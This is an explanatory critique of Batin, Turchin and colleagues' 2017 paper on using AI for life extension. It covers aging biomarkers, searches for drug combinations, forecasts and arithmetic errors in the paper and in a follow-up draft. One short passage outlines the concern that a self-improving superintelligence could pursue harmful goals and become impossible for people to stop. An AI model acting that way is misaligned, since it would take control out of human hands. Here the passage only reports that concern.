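# "Artificial Intelligence in Life Extension" (2017) by Batin, Turchin and colleagues

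## The authors, the foundation and the paper's starting point

Life extension is the attempt to help people live much longer than they do now, chiefly by slowing aging. In *Artificial Intelligence in Life Extension* (2017), Mikhail Batin, Alexey Turchin and colleagues survey what artificial intelligence could contribute to it, from the machine-learning software of the time to machines far more capable than any person. The paper appeared in the Slovenian computing journal *Informatica* 41(4), pages 401 to 417. It was unusual for that journal because two of its five authors ran a Russian foundation that campaigns against aging, and because it combines a literature review with advice to readers on how to stay alive.

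*Informatica* received the manuscript on 31 August 2017 and published the issue, *Vol. 41 No. 4 (2017)*, on 29 December. Batin and colleagues dated their preprint 26 August, and the journal's web page for the article has 27 December. The abstracts also differ, which matters more. In the web version, Batin and colleagues conclude that a superintelligence developed from medical AI "is intrinsically safer" than a military one, but in print they only suggest that it "could be safer", and they should be judged by the printed wording.

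The special issue was about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. In their *Guest Editors' Introduction to the Special Issue on "Superintelligence"* (2017), Ryan Carey, Matthijs Maas, Nell Watson and Roman Yampolskiy sort the seven papers into four that describe the strategic landscape and three that argue for particular kinds of research. They put the life-extension survey in the landscape group. The other three papers in that group cover how superintelligence might cause or relieve suffering on an astronomical scale (Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor), why experts disagree about the danger (Seth Baum, Anthony Barrett and Yampolskiy), and the mental faculties a self-improving machine would need (David Jilk). Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay wrote two of the research proposals, one on the mammalian roots of human values and one on mathematical software. Daniel Eth wrote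 the third, a case for tiny brain probes that might make a copied human brain the first human-level AI.

In their summary of the survey, the editors wrongly credit Batin and Turchin's team with finding that medical superintelligence might help people reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds more than a year of life expectancy for every year that passes. Batin and colleagues hoped that the limited AI of the 2010s and 2020s would help living people reach escape velocity much earlier, so that those people would still be alive when superintelligence came. All their practical advice depends on that order of events.

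### Batin, Turchin and the foundation

Batin came to the problem of aging through regional politics. In *Mikhail Batin's Crusade Against Aging*, an interview on the longevity site Lifespan.io, he recalls training as a social worker and heading the social policy committee of the parliament in Kostroma, a Russian region. He concluded that everyone such work helped would still grow frail and die, however well it went. In 2007 he started a Society for Life Extension, which held rallies and organized petitions. According to the site's profile, *Mikhail Batin*, he founded the Science for Life Extension Foundation a year later.

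The foundation wanted public money and a coordinated research program, and in October 2008 it set up a working group for a plan named Science Against Aging. *Science Against Aging*, a post on the longevity blog Fight Aging!, quotes the plan's estimate that a major project to defeat aging would cost only about $30 billion and could succeed within a few decades. Four years later, Batin and Turchin were among ten people who met in Moscow to start a Longevity Party. Maria Konovalenko (2012) explained in *Russians Create the "Longevity Party"* that they still needed representatives in 42 regions and a founding meeting before they could register the party. Batin, who moved to Los Angeles after the war in Ukraine began, now says that political pressure from below became virtually impossible in Russia.

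Turchin studied physics and art history at Moscow State University and joined the foundation in 2010, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Constructing a roadmap to immortality?* (2016). By then he had written *Structure of the Global Catastrophe* (2008), a book about the ways humanity could die out this century. In *Futurology. XXI Century: Immortality or Global Catastrophe* (2012), he and Batin present physical immortality and global catastrophe as the two possible futures, and say the choice between them may come this century.

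In 2015 Turchin drew the same pair of futures as two charts, each with a Plan A and three fallbacks. In the *Plan of Action to Prevent Human Extinction Risks*, Plan A is to prevent a catastrophe, Plan B to survive one, Plan C to leave traces of humanity behind, and Plan D a collection of improbable ideas. He launched it in *Roadmap* (2015) by offering $50 for any prevention method he had missed. Turchin's *Immortality Roadmap* (2015), which he made with Konovalenko and Batin, has the same shape:

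- Plan A is to stay alive until someone builds a friendly AI, moving from one life-extension method to the next as each becomes available.
- Plan B is cryonics, the freezing of a body after death in the hope of later revival.
- Plan C is digital immortality: recording so much about a person that a future AI could reconstruct them.
- Plan D is the hope that immortality already exists in some form. Turchin concedes that this one is really a bet.

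In the comments under that post, he mentions he is writing a book chapter called "AI in life extension". The *Informatica* paper almost certainly developed from that chapter, and it uses the same labels for Plans A, B and C as the post.

### The co-authors and their interests

The other three authors came from outside the foundation. Sergey Markov was affiliated with ActiveBusinessCollection, a Moscow company, and Alisa Zhila with IBM Watson, IBM's AI business. David Denkenberger was affiliated with Tennessee State University, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters. Batin and colleagues declare no research funding or conflict of interest.

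That second declaration leaves out connections a reader would want to know about. The survey includes a favorable description of IBM's Watson for Oncology, a cancer-treatment adviser, and Zhila worked for IBM. The authors also urge readers to join patient organizations that fight aging, and the one they cite is Open Longevity, where Batin was chief executive. In September 2017, between the paper's submission and its publication, the group was preparing to sell a cryptocurrency token called YEAR, according to Fight Aging!'s *Open Longevity is Attempting the ICO Route for Fundraising* (2017). The money was to pay for three small trials and an online health service with an AI-based adviser, and token holders would vote on which trials came next. Open Longevity was a nonprofit and promised not to patent its therapies, so nothing here suggests that Batin stood to get rich.

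Open Longevity existed by 2017, although Batin says in the Lifespan.io interview that "in 2020, we created Open Longevity". He and his co-authors cited its website in 2017, and Fight Aging! published the group's announcement of its first "Longevity School", which opened in Montenegro on 29 March of that year, in *The Open Longevity Initiative Works Towards Organization of Trials*. Batin mentions 2020 just after explaining that the organization had to become international, so he may mean a relaunch.

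### The ideas the argument needs

Batin and colleagues divide the future of AI into the same three stages as a 2017 report on military AI that Maas, one of the guest editors, co-wrote. Narrow AI beats humans at one specific task. A program that reads MRI scans cannot recognize faces, even if both skills rely on the same learning method, because each needs its own training. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) performs at the human level in many areas. It can hold a conversation, follow the context of most situations and do most intellectual work. The authors set no threshold for "many" or "most", so readers could disagree about when this stage begins. Superintelligence surpasses humans in every respect and exceeds the intelligence of human civilization as a whole. The guest editors' introduction uses a less demanding definition, which requires a system to greatly exceed human performance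 in virtually all domains of interest.

The paper's central medical term is geroprotector, a drug or other intervention that slows aging and so lengthens life. Its examples include metformin, an old diabetes drug that extends the lives of worms, and rapamycin, which does the same for mice. Nobody has shown that either lengthens human life, partly because a direct test would take decades. The emphasis on such drugs was typical of Batin's circle. The writer of Fight Aging! complained that Open Longevity focused too much on tinkering with metabolism and should concentrate on repairing the damage that causes aging.

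To avoid waiting decades for results, researchers need an aging biomarker, a measurement of the body that predicts remaining life better than age in years does. Gray hair is a poor biomarker because dyeing it doesn't change life expectancy. Blood pressure is better because it has a causal link to death. Batin and colleagues also require a biomarker to be reversible, so that it improves if a treatment reverses aging. Researchers can combine several measurements into a "biological age", which may be higher or lower than a person's age in years. The field still uses these concepts, and Wilczok (2025) reviews deep learning in aging research under much the same headings.

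The Gompertz law describes what a geroprotector is up against. An adult's yearly risk of death grows exponentially with age, so that at age x it is roughly A·e^(Bx), where A sets the starting level and B the speed of the climb. The authors use a doubling time of seven years, which makes B about 0.1; other estimates run to eight. With a doubling every seven years, a person of 65 faces 32 times the risk of a person of 30. (The paper's citation for the law has gone astray. Its two reference numbers lead to a study of rapamycin in mice and an essay on cryonics.)

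Longevity escape velocity is the British gerontologist Aubrey de Grey's name for the point at which medical progress adds more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. If someone can expect to live another 20 years and a year of progress adds three months, that person has 19 years and three months left at the end of the year. If progress adds thirteen months, the person has 20 years and one month left. This doesn't require a complete cure for aging, but new treatments have to keep arriving fast enough, which is why Batin, Turchin and colleagues measure delay in lives lost.

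The last idea is that advanced AI could be dangerous. The mathematician I. J. Good pointed out in 1965 that a machine able to redesign itself could end up far beyond human intelligence. For that reason, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) the authors cite repeatedly, expects the step from AGI to superintelligence to be short. He also defends the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If he is right, a highly intelligent machine could have harmful goals, and people might be unable to stop it by the time they noticed. Carey and colleagues thought it complacent to be confident either way about whether superintelligence would be harmful by default. This was awkward for Batin and Turchin, who were counting on AI to abolish death, because Turchin had also listed it among the things that could cause human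 extinction.

### How long would people live without aging?

Batin and colleagues justify their focus on aging with a calculation. They take the yearly death risk of a ten-year-old American girl, 0.000084, from an official US life table. A person who kept that risk for life, they write, would have a life expectancy of 5,925 years, compared with the real figure of 81.

The inputs are reasonable. In the Social Security Administration's *Period Life Table, 2010*, nine-year-old girls have a yearly risk of 0.000090 and newborn girls a life expectancy of 80.94 years. The answer is wrong, though. If the risk stays at h every year, the share of people still alive after t years is e^(−ht), and two figures follow from that:

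- Mean lifespan = 1/h = 1/0.000084, or about 11,900 years. This is what "life expectancy" normally means.
- Median lifespan, the age by which half have died, = ln 2/h = 0.693/0.000084, or about 8,250 years.

The published figure of 5,925 years is neither of these, since about 61% of people would still be alive after that long at this risk. Most likely, someone divided 0.5 by 0.000084, got 5,952 and swapped two digits. That calculation adds up the yearly risks until they reach one half, ignoring that only survivors can die. The resulting error is negligible over a decade but large over thousands of years.

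A ten-year-old girl's risk of death also understates that of an ageless adult, who would drive, drink and work on building sites. In the discussion under the *Immortality Roadmap*, Turchin had said that any method without AI and copies of the mind would limit lifespan to 1,000 years. A mean lifespan of 1,000 years corresponds to a yearly risk of death of 0.001, about twelve times the girl's.

The conclusion that aging causes most deaths still holds. At the girl's constant risk, fewer than 1 person in 100 would die before the age of 81. At twelve times that risk, about 8 in 100 would. In the real United States, more than three quarters of deaths come at 65 or later, and five kinds of disease that become much more common with age (heart disease, stroke, cancer, chronic lung disease and Alzheimer's) account for 59.9% of all deaths. These figures don't show whether anyone can hold the risk down,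 and the authors turn to AI to do that.

Batin, Turchin and colleagues want people to use narrow AI now to find drugs that slow aging, and measurements that prove the drugs work, so that more people alive today survive until AI is more advanced. Once AI nears the human level, they want people to merge with it through implants and brain-computer interfaces, which they think might also make AI safer. Superintelligence would then rebuild bodies and copy minds into computers until the chance of dying fell close to zero.

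## Narrow AI: measuring aging and searching for drug combinations

Since lifespan trials in people would take decades, Batin and colleagues want researchers to judge geroprotectors by aging biomarkers. Most of these drugs lengthen a mouse's life by only 10–15%. The authors guess, without citing a source, that the gain in people would be about 5%, because longer lives are harder to extend. For a larger effect, they propose giving several drugs at once and using machine learning to pick promising combinations, since nobody could test them all.

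If ten drugs each lengthened life by 5% and their effects multiplied, together they would lengthen it by 63% (1.05^10 = 1.63). That would raise a life expectancy of 81 to about 132.

### Counting the combinations

Each drug is either present or absent, so ten drugs give 2^10 = 1,024 combinations and twenty give 2^20, a little over a million. Batin and colleagues use these figures to show that testing every combination is hopeless. Both totals include the group that gets no drug and the groups that get only one. The calculation uses only one dose of each drug. With three possible doses, each drug has four settings, including zero, and ten drugs give 4^10 = 1,048,576 combinations, the same number as twenty drugs at one dose.

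Batin, Turchin and colleagues recommend starting with pairs, which are more manageable. Ten drugs make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. Testing them in mice would still be slow. *An aging Interventions Testing Program* (Miller, Harrison and colleagues, 2007) describes the design of the US National Institute on Aging's mouse testing program. The program tests each treatment on 36 female and 44 male mice at each of three laboratories, or 240 mice in all, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change in mean lifespan. It typically takes on four to six treatments a year. At five a year, 45 pairs would take nine years, 190 pairs 38 years and 1,024 combinations about two centuries. Detecting a 5% change would require about four times as many mice.

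The number of these experiments needed depends on how the drugs interact. If their effects add up, ten single-drug experiments are enough to predict the effect of every combination. If drugs help or hinder one another only in pairs, 55 experiments are enough (ten single drugs and 45 pairs). All 1,024 are needed only if groups of three or more drugs have effects that can't be predicted from the pairs. Batin and colleagues know that some drugs are incompatible, but they don't consider how many drugs interact at once.

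Batin, Turchin and colleagues compare the search for drug combinations to the board game Go, which also has far too many possibilities to examine one by one. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best players, used a neural network trained on earlier games to concentrate on promising moves. They suggest that a network trained on the properties of chemicals could likewise focus the search on promising drugs.

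Searching for drug combinations is like Go in the number of possibilities, but the feedback is much worse. Because the rules of Go are exact, a computer can play millions of games and determine the winner of each with certainty. A mouse experiment takes about three years, and its result is a noisy average over a few hundred animals. Batin and colleagues mention that a campaign to fund a mouse test of just one combination failed to raise the money. Without a quick and reliable score for each combination, a neural network has very little to learn from. A good biomarker could supply that score, so the drug search depends on finding one.

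### Guessing a person's age from a blood test

The main evidence that AI could find such biomarkers came from a team led by Insilico Medicine, a drug-discovery startup. In *Deep biomarkers of human aging*, Putin, Mamoshina and colleagues (2016) used 62,419 anonymous blood tests from routine checkups at a Russian laboratory chain. Each record included the person's age, sex and 46 blood measurements, 41 of which they kept. They trained 40 neural networks to predict age from nine tenths of the records, combined the predictions of the best 21, and tested the combined system on the remaining 6,242 people. Its predictions were off by 5.55 years on average and fell within ten years of the person's actual age in 83.5% of cases. Albumin, a blood protein, mattered most to the predictions, followed by glucose.

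The system was less accurate when Putin and colleagues put it on a website and collected 1,563 blood tests from people who also gave their real age. These users left out 18.5 of the measurements on average, and the system's estimate was within ten years of the real age for only 64.5% of them.

The more serious limitation is that the networks learned to predict people's ages, which were already known, rather than how long they had left to live. Putin and colleagues had no patient records, so they couldn't have trained the networks on deaths. Batin and colleagues describe the wider obstacle, which is that most learning algorithms need labeled examples, but most cheap medical data has no useful labels. A hospital may hold thousands of heart recordings without knowing which disease each patient had. Age is the exception, because nearly every record includes it.

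Batin and colleagues call this blood test the "only one known attempt" to use AI to predict aging biomarkers, but a few pages earlier they describe how Gero, then a Moscow startup, had used a neural network to turn movement data from wearable devices into a biomarker of aging. The reference they give for Gero's work leads to a report on AI in defense. Researchers had also been using simpler machine learning for years to estimate age from chemical marks on DNA. Putin and colleagues acknowledge that the best-known of these "epigenetic clocks", published by Steve Horvath in 2013, tracked age more closely than their own system.

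Gero's full results appeared in March 2018, and they count against the whole approach of predicting age. One of the authors was Sergei Markov of ActiveBusinessCollection, who had also co-written the survey that recommended Gero's work, another connection missing from its declaration of no conflicts. Pyrkov, Slipensky and colleagues (2018), in *Extracting biological age from biomedical data via deep learning*, took week-long movement recordings from a US health survey and linked them to death records for 7,837 people, 701 of whom had died. They then compared three ways of estimating age:

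| Method | Correlation with real age | Extra risk of death in people who seemed old for their age |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical summary, not trained on age | 0.59 | 45% |
| Linear regression trained on age | 0.68 | 31% |
| Deep neural network trained on age | 0.75 | 5% (not significant) |

The risks are adjusted for real age, sex, smoking, diabetes and high blood pressure. Methods that predicted age more accurately were worse at predicting who would die. This makes sense, because a perfect method would put every 60-year-old at 60, whether they were fit or dying. The useful information is in the gap between predicted and real age, which training reduces.

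Pyrkov and colleagues got a better result when they trained a network directly on the deaths. People it rated as high-risk had a 53% higher risk of dying. Much of that difference came from how active people were. Once the team adjusted for average daily activity, the figure fell to 15%, and none of the age-estimating methods added anything significant.

### Do aging clocks respond to treatment?

Researchers have since built aging clocks from many kinds of data. *Deep learning and generative artificial intelligence in aging research* (Wilczok, 2025) lists 25 that use deep learning, with inputs including chest X-rays, gut bacteria, and photographs of hands. One estimates age from the corner of the eye with an average error of 1.9 years. Nearly all the accuracy figures in the list measure how well a clock predicts calendar age, which Gero's results suggest is the wrong thing to maximize.

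Some clocks do carry information about health. *Deep biomarkers of aging and longevity* (Zhavoronkov, Li and colleagues, 2019), a review by Insilico researchers and others, describes later blood-test clocks on which people who seemed younger than their age lived longer, and smokers seemed older than theirs. It also reports that networks trained on Canadians or Eastern Europeans underestimated the ages of South Koreans. That might mean South Koreans age more slowly, or only that their blood differs. Cohen, Morissette-Thomas and colleagues (2016) had already raised this problem in a comment on the original blood test, *Deep biomarkers of aging are population-dependent*.

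A clock that predicts death is useful for testing drugs only if its reading also moves in the right direction when a treatment changes the risk of death. A clock might get this wrong for rapamycin, which is among the best geroprotectors known in mice but raises blood glucose in old mice. Glucose was the second most important measurement in the 2016 blood test, so a similar clock for mice might show rapamycin speeding up aging even though the drug lengthens their lives.

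Zhavoronkov and colleagues accept that a clock can be sensitive to diseases but not to treatments, and they propose sorting clocks on that basis. According to Wilczok, research consortia that set standards for biomarkers now require them to respond to treatment. But someone has to check the clock against deaths in a trial, which is the decades-long experiment that biomarkers were supposed to replace.

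That check is feasible in mice, and the best result so far is encouraging. *Discrimination of normal from slow-aging mice by plasma metabolomic and proteomic features* (2025) describes blood samples from 278 mice, some untreated and the rest on one of five treatments that slow aging. The researchers measured about 12,000 small molecules and 17,000 protein fragments. When they trained a machine-learning model on any four of the treatments, it predicted longer lives for mice on the fifth. This is close to what Batin and colleagues wanted. A harder test would be to predict the results of drugs whose effect on lifespan nobody yet knows.

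Nothing comparable exists for people. Kobelyatskaya, Tkacheva and colleagues (2026) note at the start of *Blood biochemical and gut microbiotic neural network models forecasting human biological age* that there is still no universal formula for biological age. Their co-author Alexey Moskalev had also worked on the 2016 blood test.

### Combining drugs in animals

Batin and colleagues write that a few studies in mice show a "multiplication of effects" when researchers combine geroprotectors. The only paper they cite for this doesn't support the claim. In *Nordihydroguaiaretic acid and aspirin increase lifespan of genetically heterogeneous male mice*, Strong, Miller and colleagues (2008) gave each mouse only one of four drugs, so they tested no combinations. Two of the drugs, aspirin and a plant compound called NDGA, lengthened the lives of males, but neither helped females.

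Later tests by the same program supported only one of those two findings. *Longer lifespan in male mice treated with a weakly estrogenic agonist* reports that NDGA benefited male mice at all three doses tested. Aspirin, retested at two other doses, had no effect in either sex, according to *Glycine supplementation extends lifespan of male and female mice*.

Better evidence for combinations came later. Gkioni, Nespital and colleagues (2025), in *The geroprotectors trametinib and rapamycin combine additively to extend mouse healthspan*, gave mice rapamycin, the cancer drug trametinib, both or neither. Each group had about 100 females and 120 males. Median lifespan rose as follows:

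| Treatment | Females | Males |
|---|---|---|
| Trametinib | 7.2% | 10.2% |
| Rapamycin | 17.4% | 16.6% |
| Both | 34.9% | 27.4% |

The combination's gain in lifespan was almost exactly the sum of the separate gains in males and larger than the sum in females, but statistical tests showed no sign that either drug strengthened or weakened the other. The combination also reduced liver tumors, which neither drug did alone. Since both drugs have anticancer effects, and well over half of the untreated males had liver tumors by age two, some of the added lifespan may come from preventing cancer in animals especially prone to it.

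Another pair, rapamycin and the diabetes drug acarbose, raised median lifespan by 34% in male mice and 28% in females, according to the Lifespan.io article *A Drug Combo Increases Lifespan in Mice by Over 30%*. Rapamycin alone raised it by 23% and 26%, so adding acarbose seems to have helped males considerably but females very little.

Most pairs do worse than these. In *Comprehensive evaluation of lifespan‐extending molecules in C. elegans*, Phelps, Morin and colleagues (2025) tested 16 drugs that other researchers had reported to lengthen the life of a tiny worm that lives for about two weeks. Five of the drugs, including rapamycin, failed on the worm's usual diet of live bacteria. The team then paired four of the best drugs. In 13 of 16 tests the pair did no better than a single drug, and some pairs canceled the benefit. Each successful pair worked on either live or dead bacteria, but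 not both. One mixture of resveratrol and doxycycline worked well but had no effect when the team doubled the doxycycline. *Repurposed FDA-approved drugs targeting genes influencing aging can extend lifespan and healthspan* reports that in rotifers, another very small animal, none of 15 pairs beat the best single drugs, and four left the animals considerably worse off than no treatment.

In mice, researchers found the successful pairs through ordinary biological reasoning, without having to search a million possible combinations. Gkioni and colleagues chose theirs because the drugs act on different branches of one network of nutrient signals, and because the same pair had already worked in fruit flies. In worms, the outcome changed with dose and diet, so a neural network trained on one set of conditions could easily make wrong predictions about another.

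Turchin still thinks combinations are necessary, and in *No Theory for Old Man* (2023) he argues that evolution gives the body's repair systems about the same "warranty period". A system that failed early would leave an animal with fewer offspring, so natural selection would improve it. A system that outlasted the rest would bring no advantage, so mutations would slowly degrade it. If all the systems fail at around the same age, fixing one achieves little. The argument explains why single drugs have disappointed, but it also implies that two or three drugs may not be enough.

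### What AI has contributed to the search

Machine learning has proved useful for finding single drugs. In 2016 Insilico researchers built GeroScope, a system that compared gene activity in young and old people and looked for compounds that would restore the youthful pattern. According to Wilczok's review, one of its suggestions was a compound that blocks an enzyme called MEK1, and it had a rejuvenating effect on aged human cells in a dish. Trametinib, the drug that lengthened the lives of mice nine years later, blocks the same enzyme. GeroScope had identified a good target, though Gkioni and colleagues came to trametinib through research on flies.

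Gero, working with scientists at Scripps Research in California, has tried to build the combination into a single molecule. In *AI‐Driven Identification of Exceptionally Efficacious Polypharmacological Compounds That Extend the Lifespan*, Avchaciov, Clay and colleagues (2025) describe training neural networks to find compounds that act on several targets in the body at once. More than 70% of the compounds they selected lengthened the lives of worms, and the effects ranked in the top 5% of those in DrugAge, a database of lifespan experiments. Using a single compound avoids the problem of drugs interfering with one another, but the evidence so far comes only from worms.

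AI can also speed up the experiments. In *Geroprotective drug discovery with an AI-enabled assay for heat resistance*, Hodder, Nunes and colleagues (2026) screened 2,782 approved drugs using software that classifies worms as alive or dead by their posture. They found 31 drugs that reliably helped worms withstand heat, which tends to go with a longer life. Many of the 31 also lengthened the worms' lives.

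Batin and colleagues wanted AI to choose drug combinations. Proposals for doing this include *SenolyticSynergy*, a neural network from 2025 that suggests mixtures of drugs to clear worn-out cells. Apparently nobody has yet shown that a combination chosen by AI lengthens the life of a mouse.

### The companies and the obstacles

Batin and colleagues warned readers not to trust startups' announcements and expected most of the startups to disappear within a few years. They also wrote that medicine adopts software slowly, pointing out that a simple rule-based program could outdo doctors at some diagnoses in 1979 and that hospitals had hardly changed since. They blamed regulation, and disputes between startups and hospitals over who carries the risk and how insurers should pay. Privacy is another obstacle because sharing health records can harm the people in them, while removing identifying details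 also removes information that an algorithm needs. They hoped patient organizations would persuade their members to share data openly.

At a 2018 National Institute on Aging workshop, researchers reported a problem that more data alone would not have solved. They had trouble combining the large health studies they already had, because each defined conditions differently and measured people at different intervals. In their summary of the meeting, *Artificial Intelligence Based Approaches to Identify Molecular Determinants of Exceptional Health* (2019), Moore and Raghavachari concluded that AI had not yet realized its potential in this field.

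Two medical products in the survey later fared badly. Batin and colleagues wrote that IBM's Watson for Oncology could give accurate answers. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described unsafe and incorrect treatment advice from the system. IBM sold most of its Watson Health business in 2022. Babylon, which the survey describes both as an app for consulting a doctor and as an AI chatbot, went public in 2021 and collapsed in 2023.

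Gero stayed in business and moved to Singapore. It also applied its finding about age-guessing to a later clock. In *Deep longitudinal phenotyping of wearable sensor data reveals independent markers of longevity*, Pyrkov, Sokolov and Fedichev (2021) trained a network to predict the risk of illness from 103,830 week-long recordings of people's steps.

Insilico Medicine, to which the survey gave one sentence, has gone furthest. It used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for scarring of the lungs, which mostly affects older people. The company published the results of a mid-stage (Phase 2a) trial in 2025. In September 2026 it announced the start of a Phase 3 trial, usually the last stage before a company applies for approval ("Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3..."). Nobody has shown that rentosertib slows aging or lengthens life, and a trial in patients with scarred lungs can't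 show whether it would do so in anyone else.

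## Living long enough to reach advanced AI

A drug that adds only a few years of life matters most to people who would otherwise die just before a better treatment arrives. The number of such people depends partly on when advanced AI arrives. If AGI arrives within two decades of 2017, Batin and colleagues expect that most people now alive will be able to use it for "almost indefinite life extension", and that it will overtake the slow work on geroprotectors. If it takes until the end of the century, they expect most of these people to miss it unless researchers make a huge effort on intermediate treatments. Because AI is hard to predict, they advise against counting on the early date.

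Drug research is sensible insurance because people could die without it, and if it proves unnecessary, the loss is some money. But the step from AGI to a treatment is missing from the argument. Batin and colleagues expect that narrow AI may take decades to move from the laboratory into medical practice. Treatments designed by AGI would also need trials, factories and doctors willing to prescribe them.

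### The forecasts and the AI of 2026

The main dates come from a 2017 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Batin and colleagues conclude from it that AI would master human language around 2026 and would have a 50% chance of exceeding humans at every task by 2062. "Master" overstates the first forecast, because the respondents expected a machine that could write a high-school essay by 2026. The paper also gives 2075 as a pessimistic date for the end of the narrow-AI era.

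The language forecast has come true. The AI systems of December 2026 converse fluently, write far better than the average high-school student and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. One could argue that they already meet the paper's loose definition of AGI, which is human-level performance in many areas. If so, AGI arrived roughly a decade before the early scenario's deadline, yet nobody has indefinite life extension. The paper's argument depends on an AI that can defeat aging, which is a much more demanding requirement than its definition of AGI.

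Forecasters still put broader milestones decades away. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, panelists estimated when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median estimate was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests.

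Those dates fall between the paper's two scenarios, so a person's age matters a great deal. Someone who is 30 in 2026 will be 54 in 2050 and will probably live that long without any new drug, while someone who is 65 will be 89. Batin and colleagues promise "age-dependent strategies" in a section heading, but they give readers of every age the same advice.

### Can AI outrun aging?

Batin and colleagues also write that AI's achievements double every year while an adult's risk of death doubles only every seven years, so AI's progress could compensate for the rising risk. They warn that medicine is slow to adopt AI and that AI's growth may level off. In their conclusion, they omit these warnings and write that they have "shown" that AI's exponential growth makes success more likely.

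Batin, Turchin and colleagues attribute the yearly doubling to Eckersley and Nasser's *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, a collection of test results from the AI literature. Many such results are percentages of correct answers, which can't double once they pass 50.

Even if the doubling were real, one of the two quantities is a test score and the other is the probability of dying within a year. Comparing their growth rates is meaningless without knowing how much a better score reduces the risk of death.

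To keep a person's yearly risk of death constant, medicine would have to lower it as fast as ageing raises it. The risk at age x in year t can be modelled as A·e^(Bx)·m(t), where m(t) starts at 1 and falls as medicine improves. If risk doubles with every seven years of age, each birthday multiplies it by 2^(1/7), or 1.104. To cancel that increase, m must be multiplied by 2^(−1/7), or 0.906, each year. Medicine would therefore have to cut the risk at every age by about 9.4% every year.

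If progress keeps a person's yearly risk of death at h, their remaining life expectancy stays at 1/h years instead of falling as they age, which is the threshold of longevity escape velocity. Someone whose risk was 1% when this progress began could expect another 100 years, while someone whose risk was 5% could expect only 20.

Over 20 years, the cuts would add up to 86%. An 85-year-old in 2046 would need to have the same risk of dying as a 65-year-old today. *Fighting Aging as an Effective Altruism Cause* (Turchin, Milova and colleagues, 2018) quotes United Nations projections that global life expectancy will rise from 70 years in 2015 to 77 in 2050. That is a gain of a fifth of a year per year, equivalent to cutting the risk of death at every age by about 2% annually. Escape velocity requires progress roughly five times as fast.

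Geroprotectors alone are unlikely to raise life expectancy by a year every year. Batin and colleagues guess that one drug would give a 5% gain, which would add about four years to a life expectancy of 81, but only once. Doctors would need another drug with an equal effect every four years, and each would have to work on top of the earlier ones. People who started late in life would probably gain less.

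### If the treatments come too late

For people who won't live long enough to reach advanced AI, the paper proposes cryonics as plan B and digital immortality as plan C. Narrow AI has a small role in each. In cryonics, a wearable device could warn the storage company that a client is about to die, so that its team arrives in time. When Batin and colleagues wrote, three companies had frozen about 250 people.

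Nobody has revived a frozen person, and the proposed methods have changed over the years. Early supporters expected doctors to thaw the bodies, and later ones hoped that tiny machines would repair the damage. A more recent proposal is to scan the frozen brain, or slice it and image the slices, and then rebuild the mind in a computer.

For digital immortality, AI would help gather a person's DNA, video recordings and social-media posts so that a future AI could reconstruct the person. Batin and colleagues acknowledge that the plan depends on how much information a reconstruction needs and on what makes someone the same person. The future AI would also have to guess at any memory the person never recorded, and no one could tell whether it had guessed right, whereas cryonics tries to preserve the brain that held the memories.

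Batin and colleagues want readers to join patient organizations that would run trials, raise money, collect data and lobby governments. Turchin and colleagues describe one attempt, Open Longevity's two-week school in Montenegro. Participants tried a calorie-restricted diet and paid for their own blood tests before and after. Most improved significantly, according to their draft, which Batin, Open Longevity's chief executive, co-wrote. The control group were people who took the tests but didn't follow the diet. Since participants in effect chose their own group, the difference could reflect motivation or health as easily as diet.

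### A life saved for 24 cents

In the same draft, Turchin and colleagues try to put a price on helping people reach advanced AI. They wrote it for effective altruists, a movement of donors and researchers who look for the causes that do the most good per dollar. Their example is metformin, the diabetes drug, and the model has five steps:

1. In 2100 a new technology lets everyone then alive live indefinitely.
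2. Five billion people, all born in 2020, have a life expectancy of 80 years, so 2.5 billion of them would reach 2100 without metformin.
3. Metformin taken from early life adds one year, which is equivalent to cutting the risk of death by about 10%.
4. Therefore 10% more people reach 2100, an extra 250 million.
5. A trial to prove that metformin works costs $60 million, or $0.24 for each life saved.

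The abstract gives the same figure of 250 million lives saved, but under the assumption that metformin adds three years of life instead of one, which should save far more people. The two assumptions seem to be mixed up elsewhere too. Turchin and colleagues first calculate that 3.12 million lives are lost for each year of delay, but a few paragraphs later they say that delaying the trial by a year would lose almost 10 million. The second figure is about three times the first, so it is probably left over from a three-year version of the calculation.

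Step 4 is also wrong. If the risk of death falls by 10%, the share of people who survive to 80 rises from 50% to 0.5^0.9, or 53.6%, which means 180 million extra survivors. The assumption that everyone is born in the same year inflates the number further, because it bunches their deaths around 2100. In a steady population of 10 billion with a life expectancy of 80, about 125 million people die each year, so an extra year of life for everyone would let roughly that many more people live past the deadline. If only half took the drug, it would save about 60 million people at $1 each. That would still be very cheap, so the arithmetic is not the model's main weakness.

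Turchin posted *[Draft] Fighting Aging as an Effective Altruism Cause* on the Effective Altruism Forum on 15 April 2018, and readers attacked its assumptions in the comments. One called the 2100 date "totally unsupported", since the only citation was a survey about AI rather than medicine. Turchin answered that 2100 was a very conservative date by which AI or some other powerful technology would almost surely have arrived. But assuming such a late date also increases metformin's estimated benefit. If the cure came in 2062, people born in 2020 would be 42, and nearly all of them would be alive without metformin.

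Another objection was that the trial might fail. One commenter suggested halving the benefit for that reason, and a second pointed out that about 90% of drugs entering first-stage trials never win approval. Turchin replied that metformin had already passed all three stages for other conditions, which answers the safety concern well but doesn't show that the drug slows aging. He also pointed to a study in which diabetics on metformin outlived people without diabetes. The critic replied that doctors move the sickest diabetics to other drugs, so those still taking metformin may be the healthier ones.

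Critics doubted that billions of people would take a daily pill for decades when so few take vitamin D. Turchin said he had assumed only half would, and that insurers could encourage people to take it or manufacturers could add life-extending substances to food. But in the draft, he and his co-authors rule out adding metformin to food because doctors need to check for side effects.

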